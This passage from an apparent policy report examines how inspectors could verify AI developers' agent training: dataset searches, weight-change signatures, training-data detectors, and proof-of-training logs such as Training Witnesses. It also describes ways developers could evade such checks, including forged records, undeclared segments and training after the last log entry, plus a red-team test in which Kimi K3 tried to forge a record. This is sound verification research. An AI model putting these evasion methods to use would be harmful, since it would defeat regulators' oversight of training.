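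The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot name models and capabilities but include no account records or sample outputs. The agencies state that DeepSeek drew on a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the first release of R1. The agencies may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. Two months earlier, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for similar claims US officials had made about Kimi K3.

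China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The point about American companies is partly true, since Nvidia openly trained Nemotron on transcripts from Z.ai's model. But Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

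In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review confirms that the practice is common, though many of its examples don't involve agents. One that does is a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. They had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. The university and Meituan did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

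Reuters also reported that US officials had raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

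An inspector enforcing a rule on agents would not need to settle this dispute, because a transcript trains the student model equally well whether or not the developer had permission to use it. But the dispute is a useful test of whether published recipes are complete. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 attributes some fine-tuning examples to an earlier Kimi model and to in-house expert models. If the US agencies are right about GPT-4o, that list of sources was incomplete, and nobody could have known this from the report alone.

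The companies that sell access to the teachers have better records. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. If each exchange had been one step in a 30-step session, the total would be about 530,000 sessions, more than Nvidia used to fine-tune Nemotron. The total does not show how many of the exchanges came from agents, but Anthropic could check, because an agent's request normally includes the tools it may use and the results of earlier steps.

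### Searching a dataset for transcripts

Transcripts for supervised training exist before the run, so an inspector can search them. The inspector might find something like the 859,176 trajectories that Singhal and colleagues reported in an early snapshot of their midtraining data. Nvidia plans to release the processing scripts and metadata later, so outsiders cannot yet check this count.

Role tags are the easiest things to find. Training files for chat models normally label each passage as system, user, assistant or tool, and special markers enclose each tool call and result. A tool call usually contains the tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format. Nvidia converted all its trajectories to one format, so a single search pattern should find almost all of them, while a dataset assembled from several sources might need a dozen.

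The inspector should then count the steps in each document, because a tool call shows only that the model learned to use a tool, while an agent also reads the result and acts again.

| Assistant turns | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146,334 | 17.0% |
| 2 to 5 | 181,991 | 21.2% |
| 6 to 20 | 249,813 | 29.1% |
| 21 to 50 | 161,295 | 18.8% |
| 51 to 100 | 105,711 | 12.3% |
| More than 100 | 14,032 | 1.6% |

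The typical trajectory has between 6 and 10 turns, but the average number of tool calls is about 22 because a minority of trajectories are very long. A developer could truthfully declare only the first figure and make tool use look modest, so the declaration should include the whole distribution.

Tool names indicate what the model was learning to do. The ten most common names account for about 78 percent of the calls in Nvidia's snapshot, and most of those tools run commands or edit files. Two of them, `bash` and `execute_bash`, are nearly the same tool and together account for 39 percent of the calls. An inspector has to group names by function and read the tool descriptions, in case a developer has given a command line a misleading name such as "calculator."

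Repeated system prompts help an inspector find agent transcripts when a developer has removed the labels. Agent programs begin each session with the same long instructions, so thousands of documents will share an opening passage. The inspector can fingerprint the first few hundred words of every document and list the most common fingerprints. Nvidia's snapshot includes trajectories from at least ten such programs, led by Codex with 19 percent and OpenHands with 14 percent.

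Those shares identify the program but not the teacher model. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, but it can run other companies' models, so an inspector who found its instructions in a Chinese dataset could not conclude that an OpenAI model had written the answers. To identify the model, the inspector needs the record of where each file came from. Counts by source are also the easiest way to spot an omission. If a developer's storage holds 430,000 transcripts and the declaration mentions 40,000, the developer has to explain the difference.

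Some differences between Nvidia's trajectory counts are innocent. The snapshot has 859,176 trajectories, the final midtraining mixture has more than a million, and the fine-tuning set of 430,000 is separate from both. The inspector has to ask about every training stage, including midtraining. In an experiment on a smaller Nemotron model, adding transcripts to midtraining raised the score from 60.5 to 63.5 percent, even though every version later received the same fine-tuning. A developer that declared only "pre-training and fine-tuning" could leave out a large part of the agent training.

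The loss mask, which marks the tokens a model should learn to produce, is a less obvious record of training on agent transcripts. Singhal and colleagues marked only the assistant's turns, because also training on tool results lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 37.8 to 27.5 percent. If a file's mask marks the commands for training but not the output between them, the file is very likely an agent transcript. A developer who converted transcripts to plain text to hide them would have to keep the mask somewhere or accept a weaker agent.

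To find transcripts in unlabeled text, the inspector could train a classifier, for example by stripping the markers from known transcripts and training a small model to tell them apart from ordinary documents. The pre-training pool from which Nvidia drew its repeat material holds about 2 trillion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 2 billion documents, and a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce 2 million false alarms. Nvidia's midtraining set contains only about a million real trajectories. A classifier is therefore best for ranking sources by how many of their documents it flags, so that people can read samples from the worst ones. Even a perfect search covers only the files the developer hands over, and the inspector would still need to show that the developer trained on those files.

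### False alarms

Agent transcripts are now on the public web, so a developer can collect them by accident. Yang and colleagues published theirs, and the SWE-HERO team released all 313,000 of its own. Programmers also paste agent sessions into bug reports and blog posts. Pre-training data has probably contained few transcripts so far, since Singhal and colleagues found almost no agent interactions in typical pre-training collections, including Nvidia's. Scrapers will pick up more each year, and a rule that allowed no transcripts would soon be impossible to follow.

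A transcript's format usually shows whether the developer meant to include it in the training data. A scraped transcript is ordinary text, often incomplete, with the role tags of whichever program produced it and no loss mask. A developer who wants to train an agent converts the transcripts to the model's own format, masks the tool results, filters out failed attempts and repeats the data if there isn't enough. Nvidia's midtraining run went through its trajectories 1.28 times on average, but went through most of the code data slightly less than once.

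Nvidia's mixture includes 6.5 billion tokens of build and system logs, which resemble the results of an agent's commands, although no agent was involved. Programming tutorials alternate between commands and output, much as agent transcripts do. A search for command output alone would flag both, so the inspector should count a text as a transcript only if it shows a model choosing its next command after seeing a result.

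A simple assistant that looks up the weather is harder to separate from a software agent, because its training examples have the same role tags, the same markers and a tool description at the top. The 146,334 trajectories with one assistant turn may include many such cases. A better measure than the number of turns is how many times the model acts on a tool result by calling another tool before the user speaks again, since a customer-service model can talk to a user for 20 turns and look up only one order. This count would be zero for the weather assistant, zero or one for the customer-service model, and often 20 or more for a software agent.

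## Traces of reinforcement learning in model weights and outputs

A developer can delete its datasets and logs, but it has to keep the model. If each kind of training changes the weights in its own way, an inspector might be able to tell from them what the developer did. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after individual training stages. Supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged from its starting model, DeepSeek-V3, after more than 8,000 training steps.

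Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "reinforcement learning" broadly. Six of the ten checkpoint pairs in their main comparison come from methods such as DPO, which train a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. In the other four, the model generated its own answers during training, and 68.5 to 86 percent of the weights stayed the same. The finding that most weights stay the same therefore also holds under a narrower definition, though on only four models.

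### Counting unchanged weights

To get these figures, one subtracts the old weights from the new ones:

unchanged share = 1 − (number of weights that differ) ÷ (number of weights)

Whether a training update shows up in released weights depends on how precisely the developer stored them. Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between values the format can store grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so training typically has to move a weight by about 0.00003 before the stored value changes. Adam, the usual method for updating weights, moves each one by roughly the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.01 would need about ten steps in the same direction to change its stored value, and steps often cancel out.

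Reinforcement learning normally uses lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that GRPO training became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in its experiments. The paper identifies the learning rate as the main influence on how many weights stay the same.

Trainers usually keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where the tiny steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes software that sends new weights from the trainer to the machines generating rollouts. About 99 percent of the 16-bit weights were identical from one transfer to the next, although nearly all of the 32-bit weights could have changed. Many of the weights that Mukherjee and colleagues counted as unchanged therefore probably did change, but by too little to show up in the released file.

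The tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as no change, also affects the result. Mukherjee and colleagues set it at 10⁻⁵. This setting mostly affects weights smaller than about 0.002, because for larger ones the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values is already wider than 10⁻⁵. For one mathematics model from DeepSeek, the unchanged share is 68.1 percent with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and 68.5 percent with 10⁻⁵. For another mathematics model, Math-Shepherd, it rises from 52.5 to 80.8 percent. An authority using the measure would have to fix the tolerance in advance, or a developer and an inspector could get very different numbers from the same two files.

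*The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounts the unchanged weights, allowing for the uneven spacing of 16-bit values. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent. The ranges still don't overlap, but they are closer than before, and recent models had a smaller share of unchanged weights than those in the original study. The 36 percent comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on a mixture of tasks. Longer training or higher learning rates could close the remaining gap.

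### Which claims survive

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, disputes the idea that reinforcement learning updates a small "subnetwork" of the model. Verma counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor (one block of a model's weights). In two mathematics runs, on models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, no weight moved that far. Verma concludes that the update consists of tiny shifts spread across the whole model.

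Both measurements can be right because they use different cutoffs. For a tensor with a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's cutoff is 0.0002, which is 20 times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. A weight that moved by 0.00006 would count as changed under the smaller tolerance but not under Verma's cutoff.

A more serious problem for inspectors is that training in 16 bits can leave most weights unchanged even without reinforcement learning, as Altaf (2026) found by accident in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. When Altaf fine-tuned small models with their weights kept in 16 bits throughout, 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most about 1 in 100,000 stayed the same. An inspector who relied on the count of unchanged weights would have mistaken the 16-bit runs for reinforcement learning.

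Altaf mainly criticizes a different measure, the rank of an update, which is the number of independent directions in which the update changes a weight matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning updates have 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum possible rank, and concluded that the changes are few but spread over nearly every direction. Using a similar count, Altaf found that a matrix of random noise scores 99.6 percent, so the high rank, though real, is almost no evidence about the training.

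Altaf prefers the stable rank, which compares the whole update with its single strongest direction:

stable rank = (sum of the squared strengths of all directions) ÷ (squared strength of the strongest)

On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measure came to about 10 percent of its maximum for supervised fine-tuning and 44 percent for noise, so it distinguishes training from randomness. It did not distinguish between kinds of training, since instruction examples, Wikipedia articles and code all gave values between 9 and 10 percent. Preference training gave nearly the same value when Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, although the model then learned no preference.

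These criticisms don't refute the basic observation that, in released 16-bit checkpoints, reinforcement learning has usually left far more weights the same than supervised fine-tuning has. The 32-bit copies do contradict the claim that the remaining weights took no part in training. However, when Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models and let only the "changed" weights move, the results matched or beat full training on every test they reported. The other weights may therefore matter little for performance, even if they do move.

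The original study found only a loose link between sparse weight changes and reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers it had written, 91 percent of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent the same. They conclude that weights stay the same mainly because the model is trained on text it was already likely to write. By that reasoning, on-policy distillation should leave most weights unchanged, because the student learns from its own attempts. SWE-smith's student learned from Claude's transcripts, so most of its weights should have changed, even though it became an agent.

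### A difference in how updates develop

In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a training method that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a small update to each matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices. In their experiments, each update could use at most 16 directions. They measured how evenly the updates spread over these directions as eight models learned to solve mathematics problems.

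With GRPO, the updates concentrated in fewer directions as training went on, at every learning rate tested. With supervised fine-tuning at moderate learning rates, the updates began to spread out after about 25 steps. Supervised updates also concentrated at very low or very high rates, so the two methods look different only at moderate rates.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers still behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. When they then subtracted the group's average reward, as GRPO does, the updates behaved like GRPO's. The answers were a fixed set, so the model generated nothing during training. The pattern is therefore a sign that a group average was subtracted, not that training included rollouts.

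Measuring both signatures might let an inspector distinguish reinforcement learning from training on a model's own correct answers. Such training resembles reinforcement learning in the number of weights it leaves unchanged, but resembles supervised fine-tuning in the direction in which LoRA updates develop. None of these studies combined the measurements, which would require a series of checkpoints to show how the update changes over time.

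### Looking for training tasks in a model's answers

Other researchers take a suspected training example and test whether the model was trained on it. They usually report an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random example from outside the training data. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Older detectors check whether the model assigns a text unusually high probability. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers and never trains it to reproduce a given text. In *WildTrace* (2026), the best detector for supervised fine-tuning data scored 0.618 on question answering. It scored 0.470 on reinforcement learning data, slightly worse than guessing.

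Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's approach to problems it was trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to detect such problems. Its detector, Self-Critique, prompts the model for its most confident answer, then shows it that answer and prompts it for a different solution. At each token it records the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If the pattern of uncertainty is nearly the same in both answers, the model probably couldn't depart from the approach it learned in training, and the detector flags the problem.

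Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 on another. Tao and colleagues trained these models themselves, so they knew which problems they had included. But two of their four test sets came from AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems per year. They trained on half of these, so they were comparing 15 problems used in training with 15 that were not.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measure the loss of variety more directly. Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, works as follows:

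1. Ask the model the same question 32 times.
2. For every pair of answers, count the edits needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer answer.
3. For each answer, keep the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the model trained on the question.

The AUC averaged 0.70 over eight models and ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. Self-Critique averaged 0.51 on the same models, some of which Zhang, Yue and colleagues had trained by following Tao's procedure. Such a large drop when a second team tested it suggests that Self-Critique is fragile.

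Min-kNN Distance may partly reflect how hard the questions are. For the four publicly released models, the questions from outside the training data came from contests such as AIME, and harder questions may produce more varied answers whether or not the model was trained on them. Difficulty probably explains only a small part of the result, since the average was 0.68 on the four models with controlled training data and 0.72 on the public ones.

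An AUC of 0.70 is too low to tell whether a single question was used in training. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the unused questions catches only about 30 percent of the used ones. But an inspector would usually want to know about a whole set of tasks, and averaging scores over many questions greatly reduces the noise. With 300 questions from the suspected set and 300 similar ones that the developer can't have used, the difference between the two averages would be about nine times the sampling error. The hard part would be finding 300 questions that are similar enough.

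Min-kNN Distance also scored 0.76 on questions used only for distillation from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. A positive result therefore suggests that a model was either trained on a task with reinforcement learning or distilled from a model that was, but it does not distinguish between the two.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, detect training data by training the model further rather than only questioning it. Their method, ADRA, gives the model the beginning of a text and uses reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the real one or one of several decoys. Texts from the original training data become easier to reconstruct than others. They tested ADRA on data from pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, but not on tasks from reinforcement learning.

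| Detector | Access it needs | AUC | Tested on reinforcement learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Answers and the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens | 0.70 and 0.64 on two models; 0.51 in a later test | Yes |
| Min-kNN Distance | 32 answers per question | 0.70 on average over eight models | Yes |
| ADRA | The weights, and enough computing power to train them further | 0.86 on contest problems used for fine-tuning; about 0.98 on distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | No |

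ADRA could still help an inspector who suspects that a developer trained an agent on transcripts. In the distillation test, Yin and colleagues trained a model on solutions by one teacher, either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The detector then had to distinguish those solutions from the other teacher's solutions to the same problems, and its AUC was about 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.85 for Gemini. A similar test might help settle disputes like the one over whether Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but the inspector would need candidate transcripts and would have to run reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Yin and colleagues' test was also easy in one respect, because the teacher's solutions were the model's only new training data.

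### What an inspector could conclude from each kind of access

An inspector who has only the final weights can't count the changes to them, because there are no earlier weights for comparison. The inspector can still prompt the model with tasks from public sets, such as those on the Environments Hub. If the model's answers are clearly less varied on one set than on similar tasks, that would be good evidence that the set played some part in training. Finding no such difference would mean little, since the developer may have used private tasks.

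Companies that modify someone else's model are easier to check. If a company started from a public Qwen model, the inspector can download the original and subtract its weights from those of the modified model. This is useful in the EU, where companies that further train an existing model with little compute usually don't have to document that training.

An inspector who receives an earlier checkpoint should first confirm that the final model descends from it. Altaf compared the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 (identical weights score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0). The true ancestor appears to be a checkpoint published elsewhere in the same project, with a similarity of 0.995. Altaf does not know the reason for the mismatch. Stable rank would not have revealed it, because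 the difference between the unrelated models looked much like a normal fine-tuning update.

If the inspector's earlier checkpoint dates from before supervised fine-tuning, the weight changes from that stage hide the smaller changes from later reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8 percent of their overall size, while reinforcement learning changed them by less than half a percent.

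If the checkpoint dates from just before the last stage and most weights are unchanged, the most likely explanations are reinforcement learning, preference training and fine-tuning on the model's own answers. An unusually low learning rate or 16-bit training could also explain this. If most weights have changed, the inspector can't rule out reinforcement learning, because the developer may have added a short supervised stage afterwards. Which weights changed is also a poor guide to the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice on the same data with different random seeds, and about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37 percent expected by chance. The overlap stayed well above chance when they also changed the data and the algorithm, so part of the pattern comes from the starting model.

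With two checkpoints, an inspector can also compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each token in a text. Verma did this for a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, using 2,048 tokens of mathematics. Half of the change fell on 5 percent of the tokens, mostly where the original model had been uncertain about the next token. But Verma did not run the same test on a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, so inspectors can't yet use the pattern to tell the two methods apart.

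A full series of checkpoints is much stronger evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run. On average, about 7 percent of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints, and the share that still matched the starting model settled near 80 percent. A supervised stage in the middle of such a run would probably appear as a jump in these figures. An inspector could compare the order and size of the changes with the developer's declared stages.

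A series of checkpoints also helps the inspector check whether the developer declared every stage of training. If the last checkpoint of one declared stage differs at all from the first checkpoint of the next, some undeclared process changed the weights in between. A developer could still mislabel a stage, such as by calling agentic training "mathematics", and the inspector might have to re-run part of the training to find out. The storage needed is manageable. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Kimi K2 takes about 2 terabytes, so 100 copies would take about 200 terabytes. The inspector should also ask for the 32-bit versions, since rounding to 16 bits removes small changes.

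### Agentic or single-answer training?

None of these studies compares a model trained with reinforcement learning on many-step tasks to one trained that way on single-answer tasks. Liu and colleagues used mathematics problems, and the output detectors were tested on mathematics, logic and code. Verma also trained a search agent, but measured the changes in token probabilities only on mathematics and left tool-using agents to future work.

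Counting changed weights may not distinguish agentic from single-answer GRPO, because both share the suspected causes of the known patterns. These are low learning rates, training on the model's own outputs and subtracting a group average.

A direct experiment would start with one public model and one set of software tasks, and train copies of the model in five ways:

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
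| Agentic | GRPO with a sandbox and up to 100 turns per attempt |
| Single-answer | GRPO on the same bugs, with the relevant files in the prompt and one reply containing the fix |
| Own transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful agent sessions |
| Teacher's transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's sessions |
| Mathematics | GRPO on problems with no tools |

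The three GRPO versions should use the same learning rate, number of updates and number of training tokens. Otherwise the agentic version, whose attempts are much longer, might differ only because it trained on more text. The researchers should repeat each version with several random seeds, because a difference between methods means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Five seeds would make 25 runs, which is few compared with the 122 that Amazon's team completed in two weeks. They should save every checkpoint in both 16 and 32 bits.

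The researchers could then apply all the measures above, but the token probabilities seem the most promising. Agentic training should mainly change them at the points where a model has read a tool's output and is choosing its next command. Single-answer training has no such points. The two versions trained on transcripts would probably change there too, so this test might detect training to act over many steps without identifying the algorithm. That would be enough for a rule that covers every way of training an agent.

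*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) offers a template for turning such results into an inspection tool. Its method, TRACE, compares a new weight update with a fixed set of reference updates to estimate how much supervised fine-tuning taught the model to comply with harmful requests. It worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without access to the training data. It has not yet been extended to reinforcement learning or multi-stage training, and a version for agents would need reference updates from runs like the 25 above.

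The final test should be blind, with one team training new models from a different starting point and another identifying which were trained with agentic reinforcement learning. Some of the models should come from a team that is trying to avoid detection, since a detector that works only on honest developers would be of little use to an authority. That team could, for example, mix single-answer tasks into the agentic run or add a short supervised stage at the end.

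## Proof-of-training records: from proof-of-learning to Training Witnesses

Finished weights give an inspector only indirect evidence of how a developer trained a model. Repeating the whole training run would give direct evidence but take as much compute as the original. Several proposals avoid most of that computation by having the developer keep a detailed record during the run, so that someone can later re-run a small sample of the steps and compare the results with the record. In cryptographic terms, the developer is the prover, who makes a claim about a computation, and an inspector could be the verifier, who checks it.

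### Re-running part of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the idea to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Their scheme has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and logs the settings and the examples in each batch.
2. It stores a hash of each batch, so that it cannot substitute other data later.
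3. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
4. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved.

The two results rarely match exactly, because chips add numbers in varying orders and round them differently. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call it ε and accept a segment of training if

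(distance between the re-run and the saved checkpoint) ÷ (distance the weights moved during the segment) < ε

If the weights moved by 10 units during a segment and the re-run ended 0.2 units from the saved checkpoint, the error is 0.2/10 = 0.02. With a very small ε, honest developers would fail the check, while with a large one, undeclared training could pass.

Small errors add up when a long training run is repeated. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier, expressing the error as a percentage of the distance between two separately trained models. When they re-ran one step at a time, the error was about 0.1 percent. When they repeated all 200 passes through the data from the same starting weights, it was about 95 percent. The verifier therefore has to check short segments. In their tests, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was often enough.

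### Forged records and the replies to them

Other researchers found that forged records could pass early versions of the scheme. Choi and colleagues responded by adding two checks and setting a stricter goal. Jia and colleagues had aimed to stop people trying to spend less than honest training would cost, but a developer hiding something from a regulator might be willing to spend more.

The first check removes the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed computed from the dataset:

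seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a short number the developer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing any example changes the seed, and so changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset after training that fits the same checkpoints.

The other check uses the fact that a model does unusually well for a while on text it has just seen. The verifier measures

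memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training example

where loss is the model's prediction error. In honest runs of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, this number peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the example. A made-up checkpoint lacks the peak. Testing 1 percent of the data at every checkpoint cost about 1.3 percent as much compute as the training itself.

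These checks are weaker in the case that matters most for a rule on agents, when a developer trains on all the data it declared and also on some it didn't. The memorization test can't find the extra data because the verifier doesn't know which text to test, but re-running a segment that included the data can reveal it. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent computer code to a segment of web text, the re-run ended measurably far from the saved checkpoint. They concede that a modest addition to only a few segments would go undetected.

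Agent transcripts could easily be such an addition. The 5,016 transcripts that trained the SWE-smith agent, at 32,768 tokens each, would come to about 0.001 percent of the text used to pre-train Moonshot's Kimi K2. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. It also requires the verifier to see the developer's data, code and weights.

None of this helps if the developer keeps no record of a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains each snapshot. A snapshot with no matching record would expose an undeclared run. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

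This is one of the few proposals that address whether a declaration is complete, and Shavit says a verifier could learn, among other things, what fraction of steps used reinforcement learning. But Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that the system does not cover small runs. The system could therefore miss agentic training of an existing model, which can be a small run.

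### How Training Witnesses works

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system meant to let researchers trust each other's results without repeating expensive runs. Saving full checkpoints often enough for close checking is slow and takes a lot of storage. The system instead saves small fingerprints of every step and re-runs a sample of steps on the developer's own machines while training continues. The verifier only has to check the finished record, which a single processor core can do.

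To fingerprint the weights, the software multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q and hashes the much smaller result, θQ, called a sketch. A change to the weights can leave the sketch the same only if it alters more weights in each affected row than Q has columns, so changing only a few weights always changes the sketch. A separate hash covers the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight.

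The record also contains commitments to the data, which are cryptographic fingerprints published early so that others can detect any later change to the data. One hash covers each batch, and a faster kind of hash covers every short run of consecutive tokens, which lets a verifier look up whether the model trained on a particular text. An inspector could search for the published SWE-smith transcripts this way, but would miss any that the developer had reworded throughout.

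Each step adds an entry to a signed chain. The entry contains the previous entry's hash and a signature made with a key that the software uses only once. Anyone who edited an old entry would break every later link and would no longer have the key to sign a replacement.

The last part is sampled replay. Once the fingerprints from before and after a step are in the chain, the software computes a random number from them to decide whether to check the step. The developer therefore can't find out which steps will be checked in time to behave honestly only on those. If the software selects a step, it reruns the step with the declared update program and compares the results. The first entry in the chain contains a hash of that program. The system also measures the program's size, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

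Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, checking 1 percent of steps. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. That overhead seems acceptable for a regulated company. But Kimi K2 has about 500 times as many parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the system would work as well at that size.

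The developer does not have to show the verifier its update program. The record proves that every step followed the same program, whatever it was, so a developer could get a valid certificate for training that nobody outside the company understood. An authority enforcing a rule on agents would also have to demand the program and the data, then use the record to confirm that they were the ones used in training.

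### The program on the developer's machine

The replays, the random draws and the signatures all depend on an attestation program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma deliberately made its code hard to read. They assume that the developer, who controls everything else on the machine, can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. If that assumption fails, a developer could sign false entries despite the other protections.

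To test the trusted program, Liu and Sharma gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 model a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data. Kimi K3 worked for eight hours without success. Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional security audit, and they don't claim that the program is completely secure. This test is weak evidence about what a company with billions of dollars at stake could do, though it may be enough for a research leaderboard like theirs. In their formal proofs, the trusted program can be replaced by a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly, but they chose the trusted program for speed.

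### How many false steps a sample would catch

Suppose the software checks each step with probability p, and k steps are false, meaning that they did not follow the declared program and data. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Caught when checking 1% of steps | Caught when checking 10% of steps |
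|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | almost always |

The formula does not include the size of the run. The software checks more steps in a longer run, so three hundred false steps are as easy to catch among a million as among a thousand.

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much a model learned, however. If a developer trained on 5,016 transcripts in batches of 16, one pass would take 314 steps, and checking 1 percent of steps would catch it about 96 percent of the time. With batches of 512, the same pass would take 10 steps and be caught about 10 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning also packs many attempts into each update. Nvidia's short experiment took 20 updates, and a developer could plausibly get useful results from a few hundred. An authority concerned about agents should ask for a much higher sampling rate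 in post-training than in pre-training. Checking every step would roughly double the compute for a stage, but fine-tuning often uses little enough compute to make that practical.

The formula also assumes that checking a false step always exposes it. A replay compares the optimizer's full state, but it compares the weights only through their sketch and one weight chosen at random. Liu and Sharma prove that if a change affects neither the state nor the sketch, the chance of detecting it in one step is only p multiplied by the share of weights that changed. If each step changed half the weights, checking 1 percent of steps would detect at least one of 300 such steps about 78 percent of the time. Such changes seem hard to find. When Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search for them on a 100-million-parameter model, the sketch detected every altered model they report.

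A developer might also try restarting a run with false steps until it happened to pass. To prevent this, the verifier registers each attempt and counts abandoned ones as failures. An authority would need a similar rule, with some tolerance for accidental crashes.

### Training after the last entry

A developer could record a run faithfully, then turn off the recording software and train the model as an agent for another week. Every entry in the chain would be true, and every replay would succeed. Raising the sampling rate to 100 percent would not reveal the extra training, because those steps are not in the record.

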